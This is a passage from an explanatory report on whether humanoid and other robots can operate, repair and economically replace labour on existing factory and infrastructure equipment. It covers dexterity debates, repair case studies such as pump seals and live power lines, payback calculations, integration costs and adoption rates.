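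Numb fingers are a better comparison, and Brooks and Binder draw opposite lessons from this kind of evidence. In an experiment that Brooks cites, a person took about four times as long to pick up and light a match after an anaesthetic numbed their fingertips. The task was still possible, as Binder would expect. Whether that delay is acceptable depends on the job. A robot that slow would do only six hours of human work in 24 hours, and it could not keep up at a station where the next machine needs a part every 84 seconds. It might be adequate for unloading a machine that takes an hour per part.

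Recent progress supports Binder's view on simpler tasks. He cites manipulation challenges that the roboticist Benjie Holson published in 2025 and considered beyond the robots of the time. Within a few months, a robotics company had shown its robots doing most of them with ordinary cameras and simple grippers. Holson then set harder challenges, which had not been completed when Binder wrote. Binder concedes that robots may struggle longest with flexible cables and connectors that a worker has to find by feel.

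Brooks and Binder are partly answering different questions. Brooks doubts that current training methods will make humanoids dexterous, while Binder asks what robots could do if an AGI controlled them. Binder could be right about that even if Brooks is right about today's methods. Brooks's question matters more to a factory owner choosing a robot in 2026.

### Human-shaped robots or redesigned factories

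RethinkX, a group that forecasts technological change, predicts in *Why will the humanoid form dominate rather than specialized robots?* (2026) that humanoids will lead for at least the next decade. Like Forethought, it argues mainly that existing buildings and equipment suit the human body. It adds that a robot with a human-like body can learn more easily from recordings of people and may seem more familiar to co-workers. RethinkX also expects one robot to be useful in many jobs because a software update could give it a new occupation.

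The Helix 2.5 trials support the point about learning from people. The claim about changing occupations has much weaker support, given Wang's account of retraining and Agibot's four months at its first station. BMW's extra barriers also show that a robot whose body fits the workspace may not meet the safety rules. Two-legged robots pose a particular problem because they may fall on someone if they lose power, whereas a wheeled robot can cut its motors and stay where it is.

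Some carmakers, including General Motors, are experimenting with robots that have arms and hands but don't walk. GM's product chief has said that hands are useful in a factory but "it's not clear that legs are". Ben Armstrong of MIT has called humanoids a "million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem", because simpler machines can do many repetitive jobs more cheaply.

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, argues in *Toward deep automation* that humanoids are needlessly expensive, clumsy and slow for mass production, where simple machines already do most of the work. Suppose that making a product takes 1,000 motions. A factory could buy 1,000 general-purpose robots, or pass each product along a chain of 1,000 devices that make one motion each. If a device costs a hundredth as much as a robot and works ten times as fast, the chain produces 1,000 times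 as much for the same money. Designing so many specialized machines is expensive today, but Drexler expects AI to take over much of the design work.

Drexler's advantage of 1,000 to one depends on keeping the chain busy. If a robot needs ten seconds per motion, it can finish one product in about 2.8 hours, or eight in a day of continuous work. The chain could finish one every second, but it would cost as much as ten robots even if its design were free. A business that sells eight units a day would do better to buy one robot. The argument is therefore strong for mass-produced goods such as phones and screws but weak for small batches. Drexler accepts that humanoids may have a role where people's work requires improvisation.

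Policy Gradients compares humanoids to the first electric motors in factories. At first, owners replaced the central steam engine with a motor and kept the old building, with its machines crowded around the power source. Productivity rose only a little until engineers gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the floor to follow the flow of production. On this view, humanoids are useful as "transition labor", but the larger gains will come from AI-controlled industrial robots in factories that no longer have to suit the human body.

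RethinkX also expects specialised designs to return once robots are plentiful and AI is mature, so the disagreement is largely about how long the transition will last. American factories took roughly four decades to reorganise around electric motors. If this transition took similarly long, robots that can use the old layout would be useful for many years, and the evidence from car plants suggests that many of them could have wheels instead of legs.

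## Can robots maintain and repair old equipment?

The robots at BMW's plant load machines but don't repair them. Robots now inspect much old equipment, and workers use remote-controlled robots for some dangerous repairs. A mechanic almost always still has to find and fix unfamiliar faults.

### Why repair is harder than operation

Repairing a machine is less repetitive than operating it, because each fault will probably differ from the last. *A Modular Dual-Arm Robotic Cell for Disassembly and Repair of Industrial Control* (Ruhe, Harlacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-armed robot being built to open up old factory controllers and motor drives. These devices arrive with warped housings, rounded screw heads, brittle plastic clips and wiring that someone moved during an earlier repair, often without complete documentation, whereas parts on an assembly line arrive new and identical.

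Getting at the fault can take longer than fixing it. Plants fill up with pipes and cable trays over the years, and installers may leave just enough room for a person's arm. A mechanic reaching behind a panel often can't see the part and has to find it by touch, or judge from the pull on a wrench whether a bolt is coming loose or about to snap.

Friedrich, Csiszar and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient task and path planning for maintenance automation using a robot system*, cite a finding that maintenance makes up as much as 35 per cent of a machine tool's lifetime cost. When they wrote the paper in 2017, they could find no general method for getting a robot to plan and carry out different maintenance jobs. Planning has since become much easier, because AI models can read a manual and interpret a photograph, but robots' ability to do the physical work has improved less.

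### Replacing a pump seal

In a typical industrial pump, a motor turns a shaft, which spins a wheel (the impeller) inside the liquid. A mechanical seal keeps the liquid in where the shaft enters the casing. In the seal, one polished ring turns with the shaft and presses against another that stays still. When the rings wear or crack, the pump leaks.

The repair starts with getting permission. MRO Magazine warns mechanics that a pump may be supplying chilled water to a hospital's operating theatres and may have an emergency power source as well as the main one. At the heating plant of StFX, a Canadian university, staff have to lock and tag the power supply and three valves before draining and unbolting a pump.

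Trapped liquid can crystallise and hold a pump's mechanical seal too firmly to pull out by hand, according to Pumps & Systems' *3 risk areas cartridge mechanical seal removal*. Technicians first refit the clips that hold the seal's rings in position and loosen the small screws that could scratch the shaft. Two technicians may then have to lever the seal out with pry bars on opposite sides, or turn two bolts in small alternating steps so that it comes out straight. Hitting the seal's flange is dangerous and can destroy the evidence of why the seal failed. But on some pumps, according to Oberdorfer Pumps' *Centrifugal Pumps*, the mechanic has to free the impeller with a screwdriver and hammer. The mechanic therefore has to know which parts to hit and judge, mostly by feel, how hard to hit them.

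The old seal can also reveal other faults. If the clips no longer fit, for example, a bearing may have failed and let the shaft move, in which case a new seal would soon leak too. After reassembly, the mechanic fills the pump with liquid before starting it, because running the seal dry even briefly can ruin it (Ampco Pumps, *LM Replacement Seal Kit Instructions*, 2020). Someone then runs the pump under load and checks for anything abnormal.

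| Step | What robots and software can do today |
|---|---|
| Notice the leak and suggest a cause | In regular use, with fixed sensors or inspection robots |
| Take the pump out of service | Software can stop the motor; hand valves and padlocks usually need a person |
| Undo the bolts and pipes | Laboratory robots can do parts of this, with a person supervising |
| Free the old seal | Still manual |
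| Find out why it failed | AI can help to interpret photographs, if someone removes the parts carefully |
| Fit the new seal and reassemble the pump | Still manual on old pumps |
| Restart and check | Software can do most of this if the pump has sensors and powered valves |

Laboratory results for valves and bolts are encouraging, but the conditions were easier than in an old plant. Kumar, Turlapati and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Valve Turning*, had a robot arm turn a valve after gripping it at an angle of up to 15 degrees. A crooked grip produces a sideways twisting force, so the controller keeps tilting the gripper in the direction that reduces that force:

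speed of correction = gain × sideways twisting force

In 18 tests of about 47 seconds each, the robot removed most of the misalignment. However, the force sensor was under the valve, where no ordinary plant would have one, so a robot in a plant would have to measure the force at its own wrist. The valve might also be rusted solid.

In *Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations* (2025), Pagliara, Petrone and colleagues tested a robot that bolts pipe flanges together. It performs each step automatically, then waits for a person to approve the result. If something goes wrong, the person takes over with a hand controller that transmits forces. The system coped with misaligned parts and a broken bolt driver, but the team gave it the bolt positions, so it didn't have to find them. In a study of manual bolting that the paper cites, about two-thirds of participants made a mistake when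 tightening just five bolts with a calibrated wrench.

### Inspection robots mostly work alone

Inspection is easier than repair because the robot only has to reach the equipment and take a reading. *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots*, a 2026 review, cites two four-legged robots at work, Boston Dynamics' Spot on a construction site and ANYmal in a manufacturing plant. Boston Dynamics had sold more than 1,000 Spots by 2023. On a typical round, such a robot walks without anyone steering it along a route someone has taught it, photographing gauges and looking for hot spots. Drones do similar work on towers, roofs and chimneys, often on pre-planned flights with a pilot on call.

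Power companies have gone furthest in designing robots around their own equipment. In Kunming, China, a snake-shaped robot patrols 10,000-volt lines and gets past obstacles by itself, according to Xinhua's *Meet snake-shaped robot patrolling China's power lines* (2026). It draws power from the line, so it can work around the clock. The grid company in Heilongjiang has a robot that plans its own route around indoor switchgear and uses sound to check for electrical discharges. The company says it costs 70 per cent less than manual inspection, according to *国网黑龙江电力 高寒电网“黑科技”亮相世界人工智能大会* (董, 2026).

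Another new Chinese robot looks for failed insulators, the porcelain discs that separate a live wire from its tower. *输电线路零值绝缘子智能化诊断机器人制成* (华, 2026) reports that the robot checks a string of 35 in six minutes with over 95 per cent accuracy, while the line stays live and nobody climbs the tower. If accuracy were exactly 95 per cent for each insulator and the errors were independent, the robot would make at least one mistake on about five strings out of six. It could still save most of the climbing, because a crew would recheck only the suspect strings, but it might miss some faults.

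Pipes are harder to inspect. Some refineries have 50,000 inspection routines, according to *SPIRIT* (2026), and a crawler that grips one pipe with magnetic wheels can't cross the gap to the next. In a demonstration, a partly autonomous robot picked up a cage with a crawler inside and moved it to another pipe, but the paper does not present this as a solution to the industrial problem. For storage tanks, companies already use submersible robots that inspect the floor while the tank is full, so the owner doesn't have to empty and clean it.

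### Repair robots mostly have a person in charge

China's live-line robots are probably the largest example of robots doing physical work on existing infrastructure. They connect wires and fit parts on local power lines without cutting off customers' power. Older models from one manufacturer, YIJIAHE, have completed more than 80,000 tasks in 19 provinces and municipalities over six years, according to Gasgoo's *YIJIAHE, Huawei Cloud Launch Z200Pro Live-Line Distribution Network Robot* (2026). That averages about 37 tasks a day, or two in each province or municipality, so the robots are in real use but not yet common.

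Robots that work on live power lines share the work with people. *不惧10千伏高压 国家电网双臂机器人实现带电接引* (快科技, 2026) describes a two-armed robot in Heilongjiang that a worker directs from the ground with a tablet. The robot uses cameras and other sensors to position its tools, and it can also trim branches and replace surge arresters. On a job in Beijing, workers handed a cable to a robot, which connected it in eight minutes (李, 2026, *视频｜太高效了！智能机器人8分钟完成电力作业*). YIJIAHE's newest model is more independent. It finds the connection points and plans its own movements, and in tests it finished each task in under half an hour. But these robots repeat a short list of jobs on fairly standard hardware, so their record provides little evidence of how they would handle unfamiliar faults.

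Clearing ice from high-voltage lines is at an earlier stage. *湖南造“除冰机器人”试验成功 破解高空除冰难题* (刘 and 刘, 2026) reports that on 2 December a robot in Hunan made its first trip along a live 500,000-volt line. It crossed the spacers that hold the wires apart, but the de-icing was simulated.

The Japanese railway company JR West has used a large robot for work on and around its overhead lines since July 2024. The robot has an upper body mounted on a truck that can drive on rails, and it paints supports and cuts back trees. It can reach 12 metres up and carry 40 kilograms, according to AFP's *Japan deploys humanoid robot for railway maintenance* (2024). An operator in the truck controls every movement, sees through the robot's cameras and feels some of the forces on its arms. JR West expected to need about 30 per cent fewer staff for these tasks, according to Digital Watch's *Humanoid robot to enhance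 railway maintenance by JR West*.

The robot's developer, a researcher named Kanaoka, was shocked to see almost no robots at work after the 2011 tsunami. According to the Government of Japan's *robots inspired by disaster* (2026), he concluded that robots would be available in a disaster only if people already used them every day. His company's next machine is meant to attach earthquake-proofing brackets, some weighing over a tonne, to existing bridges.

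Nuclear sites have used robots for maintenance the longest, because radiation keeps people out. In 1998, teleoperated equipment replaced a major component of JET, an experimental fusion reactor in England, according to Pagliara and colleagues. Decommissioning a wrecked reactor is much slower. An estimated 880 tonnes of melted fuel and debris remain at Fukushima. A remote-controlled device brought out the first sample in November 2024, and it weighed 0.7 grams.

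Robots can also repair very old pipes if the fault is always the same. CISBOT, a robot from the American company ULC Robotics, travels through cast-iron gas mains, some of them a century old. Controlled by an operator above ground, it drills a hole at each joint and injects sealant while the gas keeps flowing. Thousands of nearly identical joints leak in the same way, which made it worthwhile to design a robot just for this repair.

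An emergency at a German chemical plant shows how much preparation a one-off job can take. *Lessons from the Field* (Lichtenfeld, Bark and colleagues, 2026) describes how staff found an explosive gas in a damaged reactor two weeks after a fire in November 2024. Making the reactor safe meant opening one valve by an eighth of a turn. The team chose a tracked robot small enough to carry upstairs and practised on a similar valve in another building. The plant's locksmiths made an extension for the robot's arm, with a loop of metal rope at the end so the operators wouldn't need an exact grip.

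The operators, more than 200 metres away, took ten minutes to drive the robot a short distance to the valve. A plant employee watched the video and told them which valve to open. They opened it and probably prevented an explosion. The team had also developed better sensors and driving aids, but had to leave them behind because the radio link couldn't support them and the corrosive air would have damaged them. Robots are clearly worth this trouble when the alternative is risking someone's life, but a worker with a wrench would be far quicker for an ordinary valve.

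### Binder's hardest cases

Binder argues that the unpredictability of repair matters less than it seems, because recognising a fault is mental work that an AGI could do. A robot would then have to reach the fault and fix it. He is fairly optimistic that roughly human-shaped robots could do most of this, although he has seen them do only light work.

Stiff cables are among Binder's exceptions, because they bend and spring back in ways that are hard to predict. He expects an AGI to understand cable movement about as well as people do, but a robot would also need something like the reflex that tightens a person's grip when an object slips. Pushing hard in an awkward place is also difficult. A person braced against something solid can push about three times as hard as one standing free, so Binder suggests that a robot could clamp itself to the structure or to a heavy weight on wheels. He thinks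 work out of sight will take longest to automate, because a robot has to rely on touch to reach a connector behind a flange or a screw inside a cabinet, and today's grippers have very little sense of touch.

His remedies mostly avoid such work. A robot could pull out a whole failed module, fit a spare and leave the repair for a workbench, as airlines and data centres already do. Builders could have more of a plant assembled in factories, which already ship complete electrical rooms, tested and ready to install. Designers could add pins that guide parts into position and connectors that a machine can join without relying on touch. There is good evidence that the last idea works. For decades, offshore oil companies have put standard handles on seabed valves so that remote-controlled submersibles can turn them at depths divers can't reach.

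### What to do with equipment that lasts for decades

Prefabrication and better design help mainly with new equipment. Suppose a waterworks has pumps that last 40 years, with ages evenly spread, and from now on buys only pumps that robots can service. After ten years a quarter of its pumps would be suitable, and after 20 years half. Meanwhile, the oldest pumps would probably need the most repairs and suit robots least. The pipes and buildings around the pumps may last longer still.

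Swapping modules can help sooner, because some existing equipment already comes apart easily. Armstrong Fluid Technology's *design envelope 4372 mechanical seal and blanking plate parts kits* describes a pump whose motor and impeller lift out together, so a mechanic can change the seal on a bench. A robot on site would mainly have to disconnect a hose, remove a clamp and work a hoist. But if the motor is removed with the pump, someone also has to disconnect its wires, which Ampco Pumps recommends labelling with coloured or numbered tape. Unless the owner has fitted a plug, a robot doing the swap would avoid the stuck seal but face Binder's problem of flexible cables.

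The failed module still has to be repaired, and replacements for old equipment may no longer be on sale. Ruhe and colleagues are building a robot for this bench work. One arm holds the device while the other uses a tool, and they plan to have the robot mill away screw heads that are too damaged to turn. The robot has removed screws, opened covers and levered clips apart, but the team has not yet published success rates. Someone also has to prepare a digital model for each family of devices, which is worthwhile for a common controller but not for a machine that a local workshop built in 1975.

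Owners can also adapt old equipment gradually, adding guide pins, plugs and powered valves whenever a crew takes it apart for other work. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, introduced some of its maintenance robots after building its tunnels, and adapted its procedures to suit them. It has unusually strong reasons to do so because parts of its tunnels are radioactive. A water company would have to justify the expense with savings on ordinary labour.

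Binder accepts that robots will be unable to repair some old equipment. He expects owners to scrap part of it and keep employing people to repair the rest. This is a small problem for his forecast, which depends mainly on new factories, but a bigger one for anyone who expects robots to take over existing water mains, power stations and workshops.

### Who repairs the robots?

Robots need maintenance too. In his debate with Cotra, Lee imagines a robot that has to go back to the factory after a week of work because of a worn elbow motor, and says it would not be economically viable. He points out that the human body can work for decades and heals its own cuts.

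How much a breakdown costs depends on the repair time as well as on how often it happens:

share of time available = time between failures ÷ (time between failures + time to repair)

If Lee's robot spends two weeks at the factory after every week of work, it is available a third of the time, so an employer needs three robots to fill one position. If a technician on site can instead replace the whole forearm in four hours, the robot is available almost 98 per cent of the time.

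The technicians would still be a large expense. A thousand robots that ran day and night and each failed once a week would need about 4,000 hours of repairs a week, the work of 100 full-time technicians. If the robots ran for 2,000 hours between failures, about nine technicians would be enough. Makers of industrial arms commonly claim tens of thousands of hours between failures, but those arms are bolted to the floor and have no legs or delicate fingers. Humanoid makers publish very little about failure rates, so Lee's figure of one failure a week is only illustrative.

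Batteries are a more predictable limit. Spot runs for about 90 minutes on a charge, which is enough for an inspection round but not for an all-day repair. Employers can rotate robots, as BMW does with its Figure 03s, or plug in those that work in one place. Harsh surroundings also shorten a robot's life. After its single mission in the German plant, the tracked robot needed new seals and tracks.

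Robots might eventually do most of these repairs. The forearm, the part that failed most often at BMW, is the sort of cramped, cable-filled assembly that Binder considers hardest for robots to work on. But a robot's designer, unlike the owner of a forty-year-old pump, can still change the design so that the whole forearm unclips.

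## When does it pay to put a robot on an old machine, and how fast do owners adopt?

Even if a robot can do a job well, the machine's owner will adopt it only if they expect to save money. Binder thinks the savings will be enormous. He calculates that a hypothetical $30,000 robot, working around the clock in place of labour that costs $30 an hour, could pay for itself in six weeks. Under conditions closer to today's factories, payback takes years, mainly because fitting a robot into a workplace usually costs several times as much as the robot. Many large manufacturers buy robots anyway, but few small ones do.

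### From six weeks to six and a half years

Payback time is the installed cost divided by the net saving per year. Binder's $30,000 robot saves $30 an hour for all 8,760 hours of the year, or $262,800, so it pays for itself in about 42 days. This holds only if the robot works as fast as a person, never breaks down, needs no supervision, costs nothing to install and has work to do day and night. A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year, so the robot has to replace more than four of them.

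Binder describes a world with AGI, in which factories make robots in the same volumes as cars. An owner in 2026 faces different conditions. Suppose a general-purpose robot tends an old machine for 4,000 hours a year, or two shifts, works at 60 per cent of human speed and is available 80 per cent of the time. These figures and the costs that follow are illustrative.

work done = 4,000 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 1,920 hours of human work a year

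labour saved = 1,920 × $30 = $57,600 a year

The robot therefore needs two shifts to do what one employee does in one. If it costs $150,000 to buy and install, and annual upkeep is 15 per cent of that, upkeep comes to $22,500 a year. Supervision costs another $12,000 a year. That leaves a net gain of $23,100 a year, so payback takes about six and a half years. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

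| Change | Net gain per year | Payback time |
|---|---|---|
| None | $23,100 | 6.5 years |
| Robot works 8,760 hours a year | $91,600 | 1.6 years |
| Robot works 2,000 hours a year | Loss of $5,700 | Never |
| Robot works at full human speed | $61,500 | 2.4 years |
| Labour costs $45 an hour | $51,900 | 2.9 years |
| Robot is available 95% of the time | $33,900 | 4.4 years |
| Robot needs no supervision | $35,100 | 4.3 years |
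| Installed cost is $75,000 | $34,400 | 2.2 years |

The yearly saving is the product of hours, speed, availability and the cost of labour, so a 10 per cent rise in any of them adds $5,760 to it. The net gain rises by a quarter, because the running costs don't change. The robot has to do 1,150 hours of human work a year to cover those costs, which makes a machine that is needed for only one shift a poor candidate.

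The robot also has to last long enough to pay for itself. *The State of Industrial Robotics* (Sanneman, Fourie and Shah, 2020) reports that makers of industrial arms typically aim for at least 16,000 hours of operation, and that some products last 80,000. The robot in the example runs for 3,200 hours a year, so at 16,000 hours it would wear out after five years, before it had paid for itself. A carmaker told Sanneman and her colleagues that it expects a robot to run almost continuously for at least seven years, or about 61,000 hours. No humanoid has been on the market long enough to show that it can last that long.

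Few owners would accept a payback period of six and a half years. In a 2004 paper, the economists Soren Anderson and Richard Newell studied US manufacturing plants that had received free government advice on saving energy. The plants carried out only about half of the recommended projects, although a typical project would have paid for itself in little more than a year. The six-and-a-half-year figure also leaves out interest. With interest at 8 per cent a year, the robot in the example would take about nine and a half years to pay off.

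An owner may not get the full labour saving. The calculation credits the robot with $30 for every hour of human work it does, but the owner saves that money only by paying for fewer hours. If the worker has to stay to clear jams and fetch material, the wage bill may not fall. According to *Census Bureau’s 2023 Annual Business Survey Provides Insight into Technology Adoption* (2025), US businesses most often reported no overall change in their number of workers after adopting robotics, AI or any of three other technologies. Some may have used the technology to produce more with the same staff, which can pay just as well if they can sell the extra output.

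Leasing shifts the risk of an early breakdown from the factory to the leasing company. If the example robot lasts eight years, it costs about $28 for each hour of human work it does, including purchase and upkeep. A leasing company could charge $29, and the factory would save a little from the first day. Leasing is already the dominant way to sell transport and logistics robots in the United States, according to a release from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade body, carried by LiveNews.co.nz as *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). But leasing doesn't make an uneconomic robot worthwhile, since the leasing company has to recover the same costs.

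Robots today can do only 0.3 per cent of physical work more cheaply than people, according to the headline of a Korean news report on Anthropic's study of physical work.

### Installation costs more than the robot

The $150,000 in the example is $30,000 for the robot and $120,000 for integration, meaning the tooling, programming, safety equipment and testing needed to fit it into a workplace. The fourfold ratio is based on what a large robot manufacturer that also installs its products told Sanneman and colleagues, which is that robots are now inexpensive but integration costs four to five times as much. They interviewed nine companies and research institutes in Germany, France and Italy.

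Others in the business give estimates similar to that company's. In *Time and Money*, a director at the robot maker Yaskawa Motoman puts the price of a small arm at $20,000 to $25,000 and integration at four to six times that. In McKinsey's *The age of thinking machines*, a partner at the firm recalls large projects in which customers spent five dollars on safety systems and infrastructure for every dollar spent on robots. The Boston Consulting Group's rule is lower. According to The Robot Report, it advises customers to budget at least three times the robot's price in total, or four to five times if they also need equipment such as conveyors. These are all rules of thumb from people who sell robots or advice, and none comes with a sample of actual bills.

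The robots themselves are already cheap. According to the International Federation of Robotics' *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* (2026), the market value of industrial robot installations reached a record $16.7 billion. If that figure is for 2024, when factories installed about 540,000 robots, the average price was about $31,000. That is about the price of the robot in Binder's calculation, yet robots don't normally pay for themselves in six weeks.

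Humanoid prices vary much more. Binder cites Unitree's child-sized G1, at about $13,500, and Tesla's reported target of $20,000 for its full-size Optimus. But another McKinsey partner says that the parts for a humanoid cost six figures, and that this must fall at least fivefold for broad adoption. Cheaper hardware alone would not be enough. Even if the robot in the example were free, payback would take more than four years if integration still cost $120,000.

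Policy Gradients attributes the high cost of integration to the fixed movements of conventional robots, which can't adapt to a part that arrives out of position. An integrator, a firm that specialises in installing robots, designs the equipment that holds the parts, plans the safety arrangements, programs the robot and then adjusts everything until the line works. This can take months, during which the site may change. *Enabling Digitalization in Modular Robotic Systems Integration* (2024) describes a project that had to be redesigned because a pole blocked the robot's path. After installation, even a small change to the product or a broken component can mean calling the integrator back. Several of the companies that Sanneman and her colleagues interviewed complained that there were too few integrators.

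AI could remove much of this cost. *Models Matter* (2026) describes an assembly robot that learned its task and needed no vision system, custom tooling or specially built work cell. The researchers estimated that the whole system would cost about $60,000, twice the price of the robot arm. At that cost, the robot in the example would pay for itself in about 20 months. But the $60,000 is an estimate for a research project, not a price a customer has paid. The carmaker in Sanneman and colleagues' study also warned that easier programming does not by itself speed up installation, because the easy-to-program arms of the time weren't robust enough for its production lines.

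### Retrofit, robot or new machine?

Instead of adding a robot, the owner of an old machine can retrofit or replace it. The table below compares the three options for a lathe with five years of life left, in a workshop that loses $2,000 for every day the lathe is idle. Its prices are invented, and it assumes that all three options save the same amount of labour.

| Option | Price | Production lost during installation | Years of use | Cost per year |
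|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrofit with new controls and a loading arm | $80,000 | 10 days ($20,000) | 5 | $20,000 |
| General-purpose robot working the old controls | $150,000 | 5 days ($10,000) | 5 | $32,000 |
| New lathe that loads itself | $400,000 | 20 days ($40,000) | 20 | $22,000 |

The choice depends heavily on how long the old lathe will last. If it has ten years left, the retrofit would cost $10,000 a year and would clearly be the best choice. If it has two, the retrofit would cost $50,000 a year, and buying the new lathe would be better. The two options cost the same per year if the old lathe lasts about four and a half years. A new lathe might also be faster and more precise, but it requires much more money upfront.

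The general-purpose robot looks better if it can move to another machine when the lathe wears out. If it lasts eight years in all, its cost falls to $20,000 a year, plus the cost of setting it up a second time. Conventional robots can also move to a new job in principle, but manufacturers told Sanneman and her colleagues that it is often cheaper to throw them away when a production line closes. Reusing a general-purpose robot will make financial sense only if it can learn its next job cheaply.

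Factory equipment tends to stay in use for a long time. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis assumes an average service life of 16 years for metalworking machinery and 31 years for industrial buildings. According to the carmaker in Sanneman and colleagues' study, developers of factory software have to support technology that is 15 to 20 years old because so many companies still use it. If machines wear out evenly over 16 years and every new one can run unattended, half of the machines in use will still be old ones after eight years. Owners will automate faster only if retrofits are cheap or the savings are large enough to justify scrapping a machine that still works.

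### Big factories buy robots and small ones don't

Factories around the world had 5 million industrial robots in 2025, 9 per cent more than a year earlier, according to *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* by the International Federation of Robotics (IFR). At that rate the number doubles about every eight years. China installed 354,000 robots that year, 59 per cent of the world total and a fifth more than in 2024. The United States installed almost 38,500, up 12 per cent. Popa (2026) reports in *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'* that installations in the European Union fell by 11 per cent. The IFR expects worldwide installations to grow steadily, by about 7 per cent a year, from 655,000 in 2026 to 806,000 in 2029.

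Humanoids sell in much smaller numbers. The IFR counted about 7,000 full-size humanoids sold for commercial and professional use in 2025. It says most applications are specialised and often need a person to teleoperate the robot, and that the lack of a strong business case is limiting adoption, particularly in industry.

Few US firms use robots, which robot counts alone don't show. The Body Problem's *The Robots Nobody Bought*, a blog post that draws on official US tables, reports that 1.3 per cent of US firms used robots in production in 2022, compared with 32 per cent for specialised software. Most firms have no obvious use for a robot, but even among manufacturers the figure was only 8.3 per cent. An earlier table, the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Use of robotics as a production technology for goods and services*, implies that about 1.8 per cent of all firms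 used robots in 2016–18. The two surveys offered different answer choices, so the lower 2022 figure probably doesn't mean that robot use fell, but there is no sign of rapid growth either.

Larger firms are much more likely to use robots. Among firms with one to four employees that considered robots applicable to their business, about one in five used them. Among the very largest firms, about four in five did, though this figure is rough because few firms are that large. Factories show the same pattern. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Manufacturing Industrial Robotic Equipment* counts plants that have active robots or have spent money on them. By this measure, 41 per cent of plants with at least 1,000 workers had robots, compared with 1.6 per cent of those with five workers or fewer. Only 6.4 per cent of all manufacturing plants had robots, but these plants employed a quarter of all manufacturing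 workers.

The cost of integration explains much of this gap. Békés, Bonfiglioli and colleagues (2025), in *Integrators and Robot Adoption*, use a simple model in which a firm automates if

amount produced × saving per unit > fixed cost of automating

Suppose integration costs $120,000 and the robot saves 50 cents on each part. A workshop that makes 20,000 parts a year would need 12 years to recover the cost, while a factory that makes 500,000 would need less than six months. The robot's price and the wage it replaces are the same in both cases.

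Békés and colleagues found in Hungarian tax records that 95 per cent of the firms that adopted robots bought them through integrators. In their model, an integrator reduces the fixed cost, because the buyer doesn't have to employ its own specialists, but charges a margin on the equipment. Firms that used integrators were smaller than those that imported robots themselves, which suggests that integrators help smaller firms automate. The number of firms buying from integrators each year grew quickly, from 1,766 in 2015 to 3,216 in 2021, but this growth required an industry of several hundred integrators.

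Small American manufacturers had no such boom. Cyprus Mail's *The robot apocalypse is hard to find* (2021) reports that MIT researchers visited 34 companies with 500 or fewer employees and found only one that had bought many robots in the previous five years. That company's new Japanese owner was paying for them. In 2022, robotic equipment made up 1.1 per cent of US business spending on equipment, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *U.S. Capital Expenditures in Robotic Equipment totaled $12,960 million in 2022* (2024).

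### A dispute over charging points

Even when automation would pay, others may be able to delay it. In 2019, APM Terminals, part of the Danish shipping group Maersk, wanted to use driverless vehicles to move containers at its Pier 400 terminal in Los Angeles. The dockworkers' union, the ILWU, had accepted automation in its 2008 contract, so it had little hope of using the contract to stop the project. But the company also needed a permit from the port to install charging equipment, antennas and traffic barriers, and the union appealed against it. The harbour commission approved the permit in June, but the city council sent the decision back to the commission. The dispute ended in July, when the company and the union agreed on a training programme for dockworkers.

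The union had won training and about half a year's delay, but dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts have won much more. In June 2024, their union, the ILA, broke off contract talks over a port gate in Mobile, Alabama, that processed lorries without union labour. Its members went on strike for three days that October, and the contract they ratified in 2025 rules out fully automated terminals until 2030.

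Ports are an extreme case, because a strike can stop a whole coast's trade. Worker resistance did not seem to slow the adoption of industrial robots much, according to an MIT study summarised by The Robot Report. This was partly because European laws limit layoffs, so workers had less to fear, and partly because leading companies involved workers in redesigning the production lines. The study would have missed owners who never proposed a robot because they expected workers to resist.

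Neither port dispute was mainly about accidents. At a terminal where barriers keep people away from driverless vehicles, few people could be injured, and it is fairly clear who would be responsible. Responsibility is harder to assign on a factory floor that people and robots share. Sanneman and her colleagues heard that many companies had bought robot arms advertised as safe without realising that the integrator was responsible for certifying the whole installation, including any tool or sharp part the robot holds. Whoever carries that risk has to insure against it, and will presumably pass the cost on to the buyer. For a small workshop, this is one more fixed cost to spread over few parts.

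### How many years would slow adoption add?

In his debate with Cotra, Lee estimates that it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype with all the abilities of a person to 100 million or more robots that are cheap to run and easy to repair. He doesn't think Starship's simple delivery robots needed any major hardware breakthrough, yet the company had fewer than 3,000 of them in late 2025, 11 years after it was founded.

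Driverless mine trucks also spread slowly at first. Komatsu put its first ones into commercial service in Chile in 2008 and took about 18 years to reach a thousand, whereas China's fleet nearly quadrupled in a single year. Adoption can be slow for years and then speed up sharply, so it is risky to forecast from either period.

Binder replies that nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050, so a few more years for adoption are "a rounding error". This is reasonable given how uncertain the date is, but it doesn't show that adoption would take only a few more years. If Lee's estimate of 10 to 20 years is right, the delay could be as long as the 20 years between Binder's two dates.

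Binder's better argument is that AGI would spread more like skilled workers arriving in an economy than like cars or trains. New employees don't need an integrator, because someone shows them the machine and they work out the rest. If an AGI-controlled robot could learn a job in the same way, most of the integration cost would disappear. If the robot in the earlier example cost $60,000 installed and worked at full human speed, it would gain its owner $75,000 a year and pay for itself in less than ten months, even with 4,000 hours of work, 20 per cent downtime and the same supervision. Binder's figure of six weeks is too optimistic for most workplaces, but his argument doesn't depend on it, because ten months would be short enough to attract a great deal of investment.

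Binder also points out that businesses and consumers have adopted generative AI faster than they adopted the personal computer or the internet. This is weaker evidence for robots, and Binder partly concedes this by saying his argument applies particularly to software. Among US manufacturers, use of specialised software is nearly four times as common as use of robots, and software has reached small firms that robots haven't. Even if an AI designed the whole installation, someone would still have to bolt the robot down, run the cables and move the pole.

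In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra makes a narrower claim, about the AI industry alone. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay widespread adoption there by more than a couple of years once AI was capable enough, though she calls this an open research problem. AI companies are already automating their own research as fast as they can, and they don't face the rules that apply to many consumer businesses. If a supplier moved too slowly, they could take over its work. She also expects earlier AI systems to have automated much of the industry by then, which would speed up adoption of the next generation.

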